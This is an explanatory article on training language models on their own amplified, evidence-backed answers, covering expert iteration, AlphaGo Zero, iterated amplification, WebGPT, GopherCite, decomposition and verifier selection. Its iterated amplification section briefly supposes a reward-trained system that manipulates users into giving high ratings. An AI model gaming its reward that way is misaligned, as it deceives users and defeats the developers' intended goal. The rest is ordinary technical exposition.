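# Training a language model on its own evidence-backed answers: iterated amplification, distillation and expert iteration

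## The training loop and where it came from

Iterated amplification and expert iteration are closely related methods for training a machine-learning model on improved versions of its own output. Both begin with a model that answers quickly. Developers build a slower procedure around it, such as a search or a team of copies of the model, that gives better answers than the model alone. They then train the model to produce those better answers directly, put the improved model back into the slow procedure, and repeat. Two research groups published the method for board games in 2017, and researchers at OpenAI applied the idea to question answering a year later. A language model that can look things up fits the same pattern if doing so improves its answers.

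### One question through the loop

Suppose someone asks a language model what year Swiss women gained the vote in federal elections. The right answer is 1971. A model gives a closed-book answer when it replies from its weights alone. Answering this way, a middling model might say 1971 on half its attempts and 1959 on many of the others. Swiss men voted the proposal down in 1959, so many texts mention that year alongside women's suffrage.

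The same model can do better with a search tool. It writes a query, and the search engine retrieves passages. The model then writes a grounded answer, which includes retrieved passages that should support it, as OpenAI's WebGPT and DeepMind's GopherCite do. Developers can sample several drafts by asking the same question repeatedly, and the drafts differ because the model draws each word from a probability distribution. One draft might give 1971 and quote a sentence about that year's referendum. Another might give 1959 and quote a passage on the failed vote. A third might give 1990, with a genuine quotation about Appenzell Innerrhoden, the last canton to let women vote at the cantonal level.

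All three quotations are real, but only one supports its answer. The verifier is whatever determines which draft to keep. It may be a person, a vote among the drafts, an automatic check of the quotation against the claim, or the model itself. Often it is a reward model, which developers train on human comparisons between answers so that it can score new ones. Drawing n drafts and keeping the highest-scoring one is called rejection sampling, or best-of-n. If every draft scores badly, the developers can drop the question. Coverage is the share of questions for which they keep an answer.

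The developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Each example pairs a question with the answer that survived selection. The developers hope that after enough examples, the model will output 1971 straight away. Searching, drafting and choosing are together called amplification, because they use extra computation and tools to produce a better answer than the direct one. Training the model to give that better answer directly is called distillation. One pass through the whole sequence is a round.

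The loop can also reinforce mistakes. If the verifier had kept the 1959 draft, fine-tuning would have made 1959 more likely, and the next round's drafts would have come from the worse model. The loop therefore depends heavily on calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80 per cent confidence, 80 per cent of them are right. Calibration alone does not make confidence useful for selecting drafts. A model that assigns 60 per cent confidence to every answer, and is right 60 per cent of the time, is perfectly calibrated but lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

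### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) coined the name "expert iteration" in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, where they tried the method on Hex, a game in which each player places stones on a board of hexagonal cells and tries to connect two opposite edges. They called their neural network the apprentice. The expert was a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations from the current position (10,000 per move in most of their experiments). It spends more of the simulations on moves that have turned out well so far, then plays the move it has explored most.

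In each iteration, the apprentice plays games against itself to generate a set of positions. The expert searches from each position and chooses a move, and a new apprentice trains to predict those choices. The new apprentice's move probabilities then steer the expert's simulations towards promising moves. This makes the search stronger, so the next apprentice learns from better moves.

Anthony and colleagues measured the two halves of the cycle separately. For distillation, they trained a network on several hundred thousand moves from a plain search, then played it against that search. The network won 87 of 162 games without any lookahead. For amplification, they put the network inside the search, and the combination beat the plain search in 97 per cent of games. Adding the network doubled the search time, but the extra time explains little of the gain, because a plain search with twice as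 many simulations won only 56 per cent of games.

They also compared two targets for the apprentice to imitate: the move the search finally chose, and the share of simulations the search gave to each move. Networks trained either way predicted the search's move about equally well, but the one trained on the shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. For scale, a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The shares probably helped because they record which moves were nearly as good as the best, so the network is penalized less for confusing two close moves than for confusing a good move with a blunder. Developers who keep only the best of n drafts from a language model discard this kind of information.

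Progress in each iteration depends on how far the search improves on the network and how much of that improvement the network then learns. In Hex, both were large enough that later apprentices, playing without search, outplayed the full experts from earlier in training. The final search player won 75.3 per cent of games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both used the same number of simulations, and 59.3 per cent when MoHex used ten times as many. The experiments used a small 9×9 board, and the researchers could not obtain a considerably stronger version of MoHex.

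DeepMind had developed the same algorithm independently, and ran it with roughly 100,000 times as much training computation. Its program, AlphaGo Zero, is the subject of Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). A single network takes in a Go position and puts out a list of move probabilities, p, and an estimate v of who will win. A search of 1,600 simulations turns p into a better list, π. At the end of the game the rules give a winner, z, which is +1 or −1. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

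l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

Here (z − v)² pulls the estimate towards the actual result, −π·log p pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and c‖θ‖² discourages large weights. The program started from random play and used no human games. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), DeepMind's plain-language account, describes how each iteration improves the program slightly, which raises the quality of the next games and so of the next network.

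The network alone, however, never played as well as it did with search. After a longer run of 40 days, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move, but only 3,055 when the network played the move it rated most probable without searching. The lower rating is below that of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015. Distillation can evidently work well enough to sustain the training loop even when the network alone lacks most of the benefit of search. There is no obvious reason to expect a language model's closed-book answers to come closer to the quality of its answers with search.

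DeepMind also guarded against training rounds that made the network worse. A new network began to generate training games only after it had won more than 55 per cent of 400 test games against the best network so far. Anthony and colleagues did not use such a test, because they did not have the resources for it and did not find it necessary. Such a test is easy to define in Go, where counting wins shows which player is better.

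### Iterated amplification

Most tasks have no rules for deciding a winner. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where a training signal could come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label an image. But no single person can demonstrate or reliably judge good work in making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, and the results take years to arrive.

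They propose letting the person call on the model for help. A human expert H receives a hard question, thinks of a useful sub-question, and passes it to a copy of the current model X. After several such exchanges, H composes an answer from the replies. Amplify^H(X) denotes the combination of H and the copies of X, and the researchers train X to predict the answers this combination gives. At first X replies at random, so H can only answer questions that need no help. Once X learns to answer those, H can handle questions that break down into them, X learns these in turn, and the range of questions widens. To reduce the human's workload, the researchers train another model to imitate how H chooses sub-questions and combines replies, and this model takes H's place most of the time.

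This makes the fairly modest assumption that several copies of X, directed by H, do better than one copy alone, even if inefficiently. If ten copies together performed 10 per cent better than one, X could still learn from them. The paper's example is a comparison of two designs for a transit system, which H could divide into questions about cost, usefulness and risk, and then into smaller questions.

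The training loop uses no external reward. The way H splits questions and weighs the replies implicitly defines a good answer. This attracted alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue what people intend. The usual alternative, reinforcement learning, trains a system to maximise a reward, and for complicated goals the reward has to be a stand-in. For example, developers who cannot measure long-term benefit to society may reward user satisfaction instead, and may end up with a system that manipulates its users into giving high ratings.

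AlphaGo Zero became strong by repeating one improving step. Paul Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), written the day after DeepMind announced the system, expresses the hope that researchers could find and repeat a step that makes a system more capable while leaving its good intentions intact. Christiano thinks tree search in pursuit of a simple goal would not qualify, but letting a well-intentioned system think for longer might. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is among those who doubt that the good intentions would survive.

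The method is also called iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, say it is aimed at tasks that humans can neither solve directly nor capture in a reward function. The announcement post, *Machine Learning Projects on IDA*, adds the condition that people must understand roughly how to approach the task and reliably solve its easy instances.

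In their 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues used five algorithmic tasks: applying a permutation many times, evaluating a chain of variable assignments, summing a function over all inputs that match a pattern, finding the distance between two points in a network, and finding which tree in a forest contains a given point. A hand-written program took the role of H. Certain basic questions, such as where the permutation σ sends a single element, always received the correct answer.

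The permutation task shows the mechanism best. To find where x ends up after 40 applications of σ, H asks X where x is after 20, and then asks where that element is after another 20. A model that has mastered 20 steps therefore lets H produce a correct training answer for 40 without anyone having to provide it. But errors accumulate as the number of steps grows. If X were right 95 per cent of the time on each half, and its errors were independent, both halves would be right only about 90 per cent of the time. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this. The amplified system was slightly less accurate at each level of difficulty than X was at the level below, and X was less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating.

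The loop still learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained directly on correct answers, and with about twice the computation per question. It needed far less from the expert. Direct training took tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification took 6,000 calls to the decomposing program for the variable assignments, 24,000 for distances in a network, and numbers in between for the other tasks.

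The distance task included a small version of drafting and selecting. To find the first step of a route, H got one candidate from X and another either from X again or at random. H checked that each was a real neighbour of the starting point, and if both were, it asked X for their distances and kept the nearer one. If the replies to a question were inconsistent, H could return a question mark instead of an answer.

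These experiments support the claim that the loop can improve steadily without a reward, given a correct method of decomposition and correct facts at the bottom, but the proposal needs more than this. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that using a hand-written H doesn't test whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn such messy decompositions. They also expect realistic tasks to require far more examples. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) also described the idea as being at a very early stage.

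### The loop for a model that retrieves

All of these systems are instances of one formula:

M(k+1) = Distill(Amplify(M(k)))

M(k) is the model after k rounds. Amplify turns it into a slower but better system, and Distill trains the next model on that system's output.

| | AlphaGo Zero | The 2018 amplification tasks | A language model that retrieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| M(k) | Network that proposes moves and predicts the winner | Model X that answers questions | Model that answers, writes queries and quotes passages |
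| Amplify | Tree search | Sub-questions for copies of X | Retrieval, n grounded drafts, a verifier's choice |
| Distill | Training on search probabilities and game results | Training on the composed answers | Fine-tuning on the kept answers |
| Source of truth | The rules of Go | A correct decomposition and correct basic facts | Passages and a verifier, both fallible |

The formula does not guarantee progress. Suppose M(k) answers 50 per cent of questions correctly, 70 per cent of the kept answers are correct, and fine-tuning retains half of that 20-point gain. M(k+1) then answers 60 per cent correctly. In general, if amplification adds g percentage points of accuracy and distillation retains a share r of them, accuracy rises by r × g points. A poor verifier can make g zero or negative, in which case training on the kept answers leaves accuracy unchanged or lowers it.

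The rules of Go limit this danger. A search may overrate a move, but the result of the finished game doesn't depend on the network's evaluation and so can correct it. A commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* pointed out that somebody wins even when both players move at random, and that this result keeps the network from drifting away from reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable, and gave this as part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments.

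Unlike a game of Go, an open question such as the one about Swiss women has no exact judge. The verifier reads a passage about Appenzell Innerrhoden, scores the draft that answers 1990, and may make the same mistake in every round. Any error it misses becomes training data, so the next round starts from a model that is more likely to repeat it.

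## Producing a better answer with search, quotations and sub-questions

Developers designing the amplification step mainly choose whether the model searches, how many drafts it writes, and whether it splits the question into smaller ones. Searching, writing more drafts and splitting the question all take more compute, and together these choices determine the gain g that distillation can pass on. WebGPT (2021) and GopherCite (2022) are useful examples because their developers measured what each part contributed, though current models search far better.

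### WebGPT

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues taught GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, to use a text-only web browser. At each step the model receives a written summary containing the question, the passages it has quoted so far, its past actions and the text of the current page. It must reply with a command to search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back, or quote an extract. Quoting saves the extract along with the page's title and domain. Each step starts from a fresh summary, which is the model's only memory of what it has done. Browsing ends when the model stops browsing, runs out of actions (100 in the evaluations) or reaches a limit on the length of its quotations. If it has at least one quotation, it then writes an answer from the question and the quotations.

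GPT-3 had not been trained to use these commands, so Nakano and colleagues recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the browser. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to predict the commands people had issued. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which a person read two model-written answers to the same question and chose the better one. The answers included references because checking whether a source supports a claim is much easier than researching the claim from scratch, although a supported claim can still be false.

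The reward model trained on these choices gives each answer a score r, and the difference between two scores translates into a probability:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_a − r_b)))

A lead of one point means that people should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73 per cent of the time.

One draft from a large model can take as much computation as many drafts from a small one, so Nakano and colleagues then estimated how many drafts per answer would use computation efficiently at each model size. Their estimates were 4 drafts for a model with 760 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), 16 for 13 billion parameters, and 64 for 175 billion. For the two smaller models, any computation beyond these counts was better used to run a larger model.

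When the largest model used 64 drafts, evaluators preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators it had learned from 56 per cent of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. A model trained only by imitation would not normally be expected to exceed 50 per cent against its own demonstrators, so the researchers attribute the result to the human comparisons.

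Most of the improvement came from choosing among drafts. Evaluators preferred the best of 64 drafts to a single draft from the same model 68 per cent of the time. After reinforcement learning to raise its reward scores, the model produced single answers that evaluators preferred to those of the imitation-trained model only 58 per cent of the time. Combining the two methods was hardly better than choosing among drafts alone. One possible reason is that 64 attempts let the model visit many more websites and judge them with hindsight.

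A 68 per cent preference is a lead of about 0.75 points by the formula above. Doubling the model's parameters added about 0.09 points, so matching best-of-64 by increasing size alone would take about eight doublings if that noisy trend continued.

The gains were less reliable on unfamiliar questions. Nakano and colleagues tested WebGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75 per cent of the time and both true and informative 54 per cent of the time, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. In one case WebGPT answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. OpenAI attributed part of the shortfall to WebGPT quoting unreliable sources.

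### GopherCite

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) put less effort into searching and more into quoting. Their DeepMind system, GopherCite, uses the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. WebGPT writes its own queries and collects short extracts, but GopherCite passes the question to Google Search unchanged and reads long stretches of the resulting pages. It writes each draft from one page, taking the results in turn, so a set of 64 drafts draws on several pages.

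Every draft consists of a claim, the document's title and a quotation, in that order, with special characters marking where each part begins. Once the quotation begins, the software restricts GopherCite to text that matches the document exactly. Without this constraint, the model quoted perfectly about 75 per cent of the time after brief fine-tuning.

The order of the template matters, because a language model writes from left to right:

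P(answer, quote | question, pages) = P(answer | question, pages) × P(quote | answer, question, pages)

The model chooses an answer before it chooses a quotation to go with it. The quotation helps a reader check the answer, but it may not be the reason the model gave that answer.

Menick and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model to rank the drafts, using about 33,000 pairs of answers that human raters had compared. Both the model and the raters were given the claim and the quotation but not the rest of the page. The raters also judged whether an answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether it was supported, meaning that the quotation was enough to convince them the whole answer was true. The table gives the share of answers that passed both tests on ELI5 and on Natural Questions, a set of mostly short factual questions.

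| Version of GopherCite | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, first draft | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Fine-tuned, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| With reinforcement learning, first draft | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| With reinforcement learning, best of several | 74.8% (of 64) | 66.9% (of 16) |

Choosing among 64 drafts raised the fine-tuned model's score on Natural Questions by 30 points, with no further training. For comparison, the dataset's own answers, paired with the Wikipedia paragraphs that annotators had selected, passed 83.5 per cent of the time. The samples had only 115 and 121 questions, so each figure has a margin of error of about 6 to 8 points. Additional drafts brought diminishing returns. Reinforcement learning improved the first draft on both sets but lowered the best-of-64 score on Natural Questions, perhaps because it made the drafts more alike.

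Searching the whole web, rather than only Wikipedia, may help more when the best of many drafts is selected. When Menick and colleagues restricted the fine-tuned model to Wikipedia, 58.3 per cent of its first drafts passed, compared with 50.4 per cent when it used the whole web. With the best of 64 drafts, the web did better, at 80.0 per cent compared with 74.8 per cent for Wikipedia. These differences are within the margins of error, but they make sense if the web supplies both more bad pages and more good ones, and selection discards the drafts that come from the bad ones.

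GopherCite could also decline a question when its best draft scored poorly, which raised the average quality of the answers it gave. When it attempted every question, its answers came close to human ones. Raters preferred its answer to the dataset's own on 49.5 per cent of Natural Questions, and to top Reddit answers that included links on 42.9 per cent of ELI5 questions.

### How far more drafts can go

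If each draft has probability p of being right, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k drafts is right, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 10 per cent, the chance that eight drafts include a right answer is 57 per cent.

Real drafts fall well short of this, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same questions. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, ran GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from real software projects. A single attempt fixed 67.0 per cent of the bugs, and eight attempts included a correct fix for 79.0 per cent. If each attempt had an independent 67 per cent chance of fixing each bug, eight attempts would have fixed practically all of them. For most of the bugs, the model evidently succeeds either nearly every time or almost never.

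The researchers' selection method, which compares candidates in pairs, recovered most of the gain available from sampling and reached 76.4 per cent. No selection method can choose an answer that the model never writes. If the model fails because it lacks a fact, search may help even though writing more drafts would not.

### Search-using systems in 2025 and 2026

BrowseComp is a common test of search whose questions require a model to find and combine information from many web pages. Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, a table of published scores, lists OpenAI's o3 at 49.7 per cent, GPT-5 at 54.9 per cent and ChatGPT agent at 68.9 per cent as of November 2025. Scores rose quickly after that. Steel.dev's *BrowseComp*, a tracker that relies heavily on figures from the models' developers, later listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.9 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 at 84.3 per cent, or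 88.5 per cent with several agents working together.

By October 2026 the top score on the Steel.dev tracker was 92.2 per cent. GPT-6 Astra was second, although OpenAI had claimed in its September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model was state of the art in browsing. The tracker also listed Anthropic's figure of 90.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5. In a separate August run by OpenRouter, which provides access to many models, Claude Opus 5 scored a similar 89.0 per cent with a budget of 25 search turns (95 per cent confidence interval 86.2 to 91.3).

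These scores overstate what search contributes, because models can answer many of the questions without it. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, from May 2026, reports on a study by researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu. When they took away all search tools, MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5 per cent of BrowseComp questions correctly. When they restored search but removed every document that supported the right answer, its score fell to 8.0 per cent. Kimi K2.6's score fell from 25.5 per cent without search to 2.3 per cent.

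In the training loop's terms, searching in that second condition gave MiniMax a g of −36.5 points. The model apparently gave up correct answers when it found no confirmation for them. This explanation fits the researchers' analysis of the searches, which found that more than half of the queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than from earlier results, and that models used the relevant evidence they found less than a third of the time. The researchers have since written 335 questions that each depend on a fact less than 90 days old at the time of writing, and models do much worse on them.

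A developer who wants to train a model on answers it produced with search needs to know how well the same model answers those questions without search. If it can already answer them correctly, distillation will add little.

### Why splitting a question can help

To name the capital of Hamlet's country, a model has to connect Hamlet to Denmark and Denmark to Copenhagen. Researchers call each connection a hop. Models often get each hop right separately but fail to combine them. Press and colleagues named this the compositionality gap in 2022, after testing the GPT-3 models on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts.

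Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap in newer models by counting how often a model that got every hop right still got the combined question wrong. Across four tasks, including finding the birth year of a book's author, the gap in the Llama 3 family fell from 72 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 39 per cent at 405 billion, with no improvement between 70 billion and 405 billion. Models that reason in writing before they answer did better. The gap was 49 per cent for GPT-4o but 18 per cent for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation, and DeepSeek's reasoning model reduced it from 41 to 31 per cent. OpenAI discloses too little about o4-mini to show exactly what caused its smaller gap.

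Models answering two-hop questions often stop at the intermediate fact. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a test of three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 such questions. The models answered at least 19 of the 20 questions for each separate hop, but only 11 or 12 of the combined questions. Their wrong answers were typically the intermediate fact, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. In earlier research reviewed in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), the final hop also appeared to be the bottleneck: larger models showed stronger signs of finding the intermediate fact but were hardly better at using it. Decomposition avoids this problem by having the model write down "Denmark" and then asking it for the capital of Denmark.

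### Errors along a chain

Splitting a question also creates more places to go wrong, as with the two halves of the permutation task. For m sub-answers that must all be right, with independent errors, the same arithmetic gives

P(final answer right) = p^m

where p is the accuracy of each sub-answer. Five sub-answers at 90 per cent give 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. At 98 per cent they give 0.98⁵, or 90 per cent. An improvement of 8 points in each step is worth 31 points at the end.

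Errors may well not be independent, since a model that knows little about a topic can fail on several sub-questions about it. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) derive limits without assuming independence. If the sub-questions are fixed and no later step can hide an earlier mistake, the final error rate is at least that of the worst step and at most the sum of the error rates of all the steps. Five steps that are each right 90 per cent of the time therefore produce a right final answer between 50 and 90 per cent of the time.

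Correct sub-answers can also combine into a wrong answer. Shin and colleagues give the example of adding 1160 and 2245 by splitting each number in half. The sums 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105 are both correct, but joining them gives 33105 instead of 3405, because the method ignores the carry. Let ε be the chance that at least one sub-answer is wrong, and ξ the chance that the method would give a wrong result even from correct sub-answers. The chance of a wrong final answer is at most ε + ξ, so splitting is sure to help if this sum is smaller than the model's error rate on the whole question. Even a chain that is right only 59 per cent of the time is a large improvement for a model that answers directly with 30 per cent accuracy.

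The researchers trained small networks to find routes through grids of connected rooms, and found that accuracy on single steps strongly affected the results. In each round, they joined a network's shorter routes into longer ones and trained it on those. A network that started with 99.4 per cent accuracy on single rooms eventually averaged 80.9 per cent on grids of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started at 79.9 per cent averaged only 19.4 per cent.

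Sampling several drafts of each sub-answer and choosing among them can make the steps more reliable. Sunkaraneni and colleagues show that a chain's chance of failure is at most the number of steps times the chance of failure at each step, even if the steps are not independent. If sampling raises the chance that each of five sub-answers is correct from 90 to 98 per cent, the chain fails at most 10 per cent of the time.

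### Tests of decomposition

*You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, a 2020 post, describes an early attempt to do this by hand. Its author asked GPT-3 how to add up a list one item at a time, then had one copy of the model split off the first number and another keep a running total. The copies correctly added 9, 3, 4 and 5, with two retries when the model failed to answer. But the second copy struggled to carry digits and once gave 455 + 38 as 483. A commenter warned that in such demonstrations the person writing the prompts can solve much of the problem through them, though probably only a little of it here.

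EleutherAI, an open research group, tested GPT-3 more systematically on nested arithmetic such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. The prompts contained ten examples, with either all the intermediate steps or only the final answers.

| Depth of nesting | Direct answers right | Step-by-step answers right | Incorrect steps | Malformed step-by-step answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4% | 66.4% | 33.8% | 4.5% |
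| 2 | 4.4% | 39.5% | 59.3% | 25.8% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 17.2% | 79.6% | 46.3% |

Writing out the steps helped at every depth. The extra text alone does not explain the gain, because padding the direct prompts with blank spaces made accuracy slightly worse. But accuracy fell with depth faster than the simple chain formula predicts. If every level of nesting were as reliable as the first, accuracy would be 44 per cent at depth 2 and 29 per cent at depth 3. The steps became harder because the model had to copy out the whole remaining expression each time and made more mistakes with the brackets.

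EleutherAI also tried functions that call other functions several times, using separate queries to split each problem and combine the results. Accuracy was 22 per cent at depth 1, compared with 2.8 per cent for direct answers, and 0.9 per cent at depth 3, compared with zero. On MathQA, a set of multiple-choice word problems, neither method did much better than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Those problems need conceptual leaps that GPT-3 could not make and that the worked solutions often did not spell out.

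Training can remove the need to split a question into sub-questions. In *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?*, Wei, Lawrie and colleagues (2022) gave models the relevant passages along with each question, so they only had to read and reason. Splitting the question helped models that had no training on the task, although the researchers traced 40 per cent of the 50 errors they examined with sub-questions to a mistake in an earlier step. But after between 100 and 500 training examples, depending on the model, models that answered the whole question directly overtook untrained models that used sub-questions. The small number of examples is encouraging for distillation, because it suggests that a model can learn to do the steps internally from quite little data. However, those examples had correct answers, which a model training on its own work cannot count on.

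Wei and colleagues conclude that decomposition also remains useful for retrieval, where each sub-question can target a separate fact. *LILaC* (2026), on retrieval from text and images, reports a correlation of 0.954 between how well a model splits queries and how often the system finds the right material. It comes from only four models, and the larger ones were better at both, so it is weak evidence that better splitting improved retrieval.

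In the most extensive recent test, *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated nine models on 1,433 closed-book questions, supplying hand-checked sub-questions either all at once or one at a time. Supplying them all at once raised Qwen2.5-72B's score on Bamboogle, a set of two-hop questions, from 31.7 to 58.5 per cent. The same model gained only 2.8 points on MuSiQue, a harder set, and 1.2 on HotpotQA. The benefit mostly disappeared for the strongest models. GPT-5.1 gained 3.2 points on Bamboogle when it received all the sub-questions at once, but lost 7.8 on MuSiQue when it received them one at a time.

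Madhwal and colleagues suspect that the strongest models already carry out these steps internally. GPT-5.1 reasons before answering, so it may have split the questions in both conditions. A model that receives the sub-questions one at a time is never shown the original question, so it cannot detect an intermediate answer that makes no sense in context. Splitting a question also cannot supply a fact the model lacks.

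Two other studies from 2026 found that sub-questions helped, and both gave the models the passages. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports that explicit sub-questions beat a general instruction to reason step by step on two-hop questions in several languages. Shin and colleagues had models with 2 to 9 billion parameters answer the sub-questions that come with MuSiQue, feeding each answer into the next question. In the first round, the smallest model got 45 per cent of the final answers right and the largest 65 per cent. The models did better than when they answered directly, but a third or more of their final answers were wrong, so the answers would still need careful selection before training.

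Search, extra drafts and sub-questions address different failures. Suppose someone asks how many years passed between Swiss women gaining the federal vote and the last canton following. A model that does not know the dates needs search, because only search brings in new information. If it finds the right pages but sometimes counts from 1959 instead of 1971, more drafts give a verifier the chance to pick a better one. If it keeps confusing the federal and cantonal votes, asking about each date separately makes each step shorter and gives each date its own quotation to check. The model then only has to subtract 1971 from 1990 to get 19.

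## Choosing which answers to keep

How much selection improves the training data depends on how often the verifier passes right answers and how often it passes wrong ones.

### How selection changes accuracy

Let p be the share of drafts that are right, t the rate at which the verifier passes right answers, and f the rate at which it passes wrong ones. Right answers that pass make up pt of all drafts, and wrong answers that pass make up (1 − p)f. The share of kept answers that are right, or purity, is therefore

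purity = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The effect is clearer in odds, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one:

odds after selection = p/(1 − p) × t/f

Selection multiplies the odds by t/f, so it helps only if that ratio is above 1.

Suppose a model drafts one answer to each of 10,000 questions and gets 60 per cent right. The verifier passes 90 per cent of the right answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones.

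| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All drafts | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 60% |
| Kept | 5,400 | 1,200 | 6,600 | 82% |
| Dropped | 600 | 2,800 | 3,400 | 18% |

The odds triple from 1.5 to 4.5, and coverage is 66 per cent.

Making a much higher share of the kept answers right takes a far better verifier. For 95 per cent to be right, right answers must outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. If the model starts at 60 per cent accuracy, that requires t/f of about 13, so a verifier that passes 90 per cent of right answers can pass only 7 per cent of wrong ones. If the model starts at 20 per cent, t/f must be 76, and the verifier can pass only about 1 per cent of wrong answers. With the verifier in the example, 43 per cent of the answers kept from a model that starts at 20 per cent would be right.

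Because purity depends on the ratio of t to f, rejecting more wrong answers usually helps more than keeping more right ones. In the example, raising t from 0.90 to 1 increases purity from 82 to 83 per cent, while halving f increases it to 90 per cent. Developers can also make the verifier stricter and accept lower coverage, which is how confidence thresholds work.

The overall figure can hide large differences between questions. Suppose the model is right 90 per cent of the time on 5,000 easy questions and 30 per cent of the time on 5,000 hard ones. The totals in the table stay the same, but 96 per cent of the kept answers to easy questions are right, compared with 56 per cent for hard questions.

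Some of the apparent improvement also comes from dropping hard questions. In this version of the example, 4,200 of the 6,600 kept answers are to easy questions, and the model's drafts before selection would be right 68 per cent of the time on the same mix of easy and hard questions. The gain g on the questions that reach training is therefore about 14 points, not the 22 that the table suggests.

### Auditing the kept answers

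Developers rarely know t and f in advance, but they can estimate purity by checking a random sample of what they kept. If the true purity is q and they check k answers, the 95 per cent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/k)

With q at 0.82 and k at 400, the margin is 3.8 percentage points. If 328 of 400 audited answers are right, the estimated purity is therefore between about 78 and 86 per cent. The margin hardly depends on how many answers the developers kept in total, but halving it takes four times as many checks.

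Auditing the dropped answers as well would let them work out t and f. Auditing hard questions separately also helps. Only about 145 of the 400 sampled answers in the example would be to hard questions, which gives a margin of error of 8 percentage points for the group where wrong answers are most common.

The auditor needs to check independently whether each answer is right. An auditor who only rereads the quotation is likely to repeat the verifier's mistakes and so overestimate purity.

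### How good the verifier has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, derived a condition for training on selected machine-generated labels to succeed. They considered a simple classifier with two possible labels and unlimited training data, and assumed that the verifier decides on each example independently. In the notation used here, the highest error rate the generated labels can have is

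1 / (1 + f/t)

At a certain error rate in the drafts, half of the kept labels are right. Below that rate the trained classifier becomes perfectly accurate, and above it the classifier learns the exact opposite of the truth. For the verifier in the running example the threshold is 75 per cent, so a 40 per cent error rate is well below it, but an 80 per cent error rate is above it.

A classifier can learn perfectly from labels that are only 60 per cent right because one rule connects all the examples, and the right labels together outweigh the wrong ones. Most facts are not connected in this way. If the training data gives 1959 for the Swiss vote, right answers about other countries will do little to correct it. A model learning separate facts therefore probably needs much more accurate data than the theorem suggests.

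The researchers tested the idea on a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. They trained it on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices, a standard problem in linear algebra. It got within 1 per cent of the right answer, which they counted as correct, 20 per cent of the time. They then trained new networks on up to 10 million of its answers. Networks trained on unselected answers did worse than the original, but accuracy nearly doubled when a perfect verifier selected the answers.

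Feng and colleagues also tried verifiers that passed every right answer and some of the wrong ones. The new networks began to beat the original once t/f reached about 1.9, although the theorem requires a ratio of about 4 for a generator that is wrong 80 per cent of the time. One likely reason is that many of the wrong answers were close enough to be useful, since 67 per cent of the network's answers were within 2 per cent of the truth.

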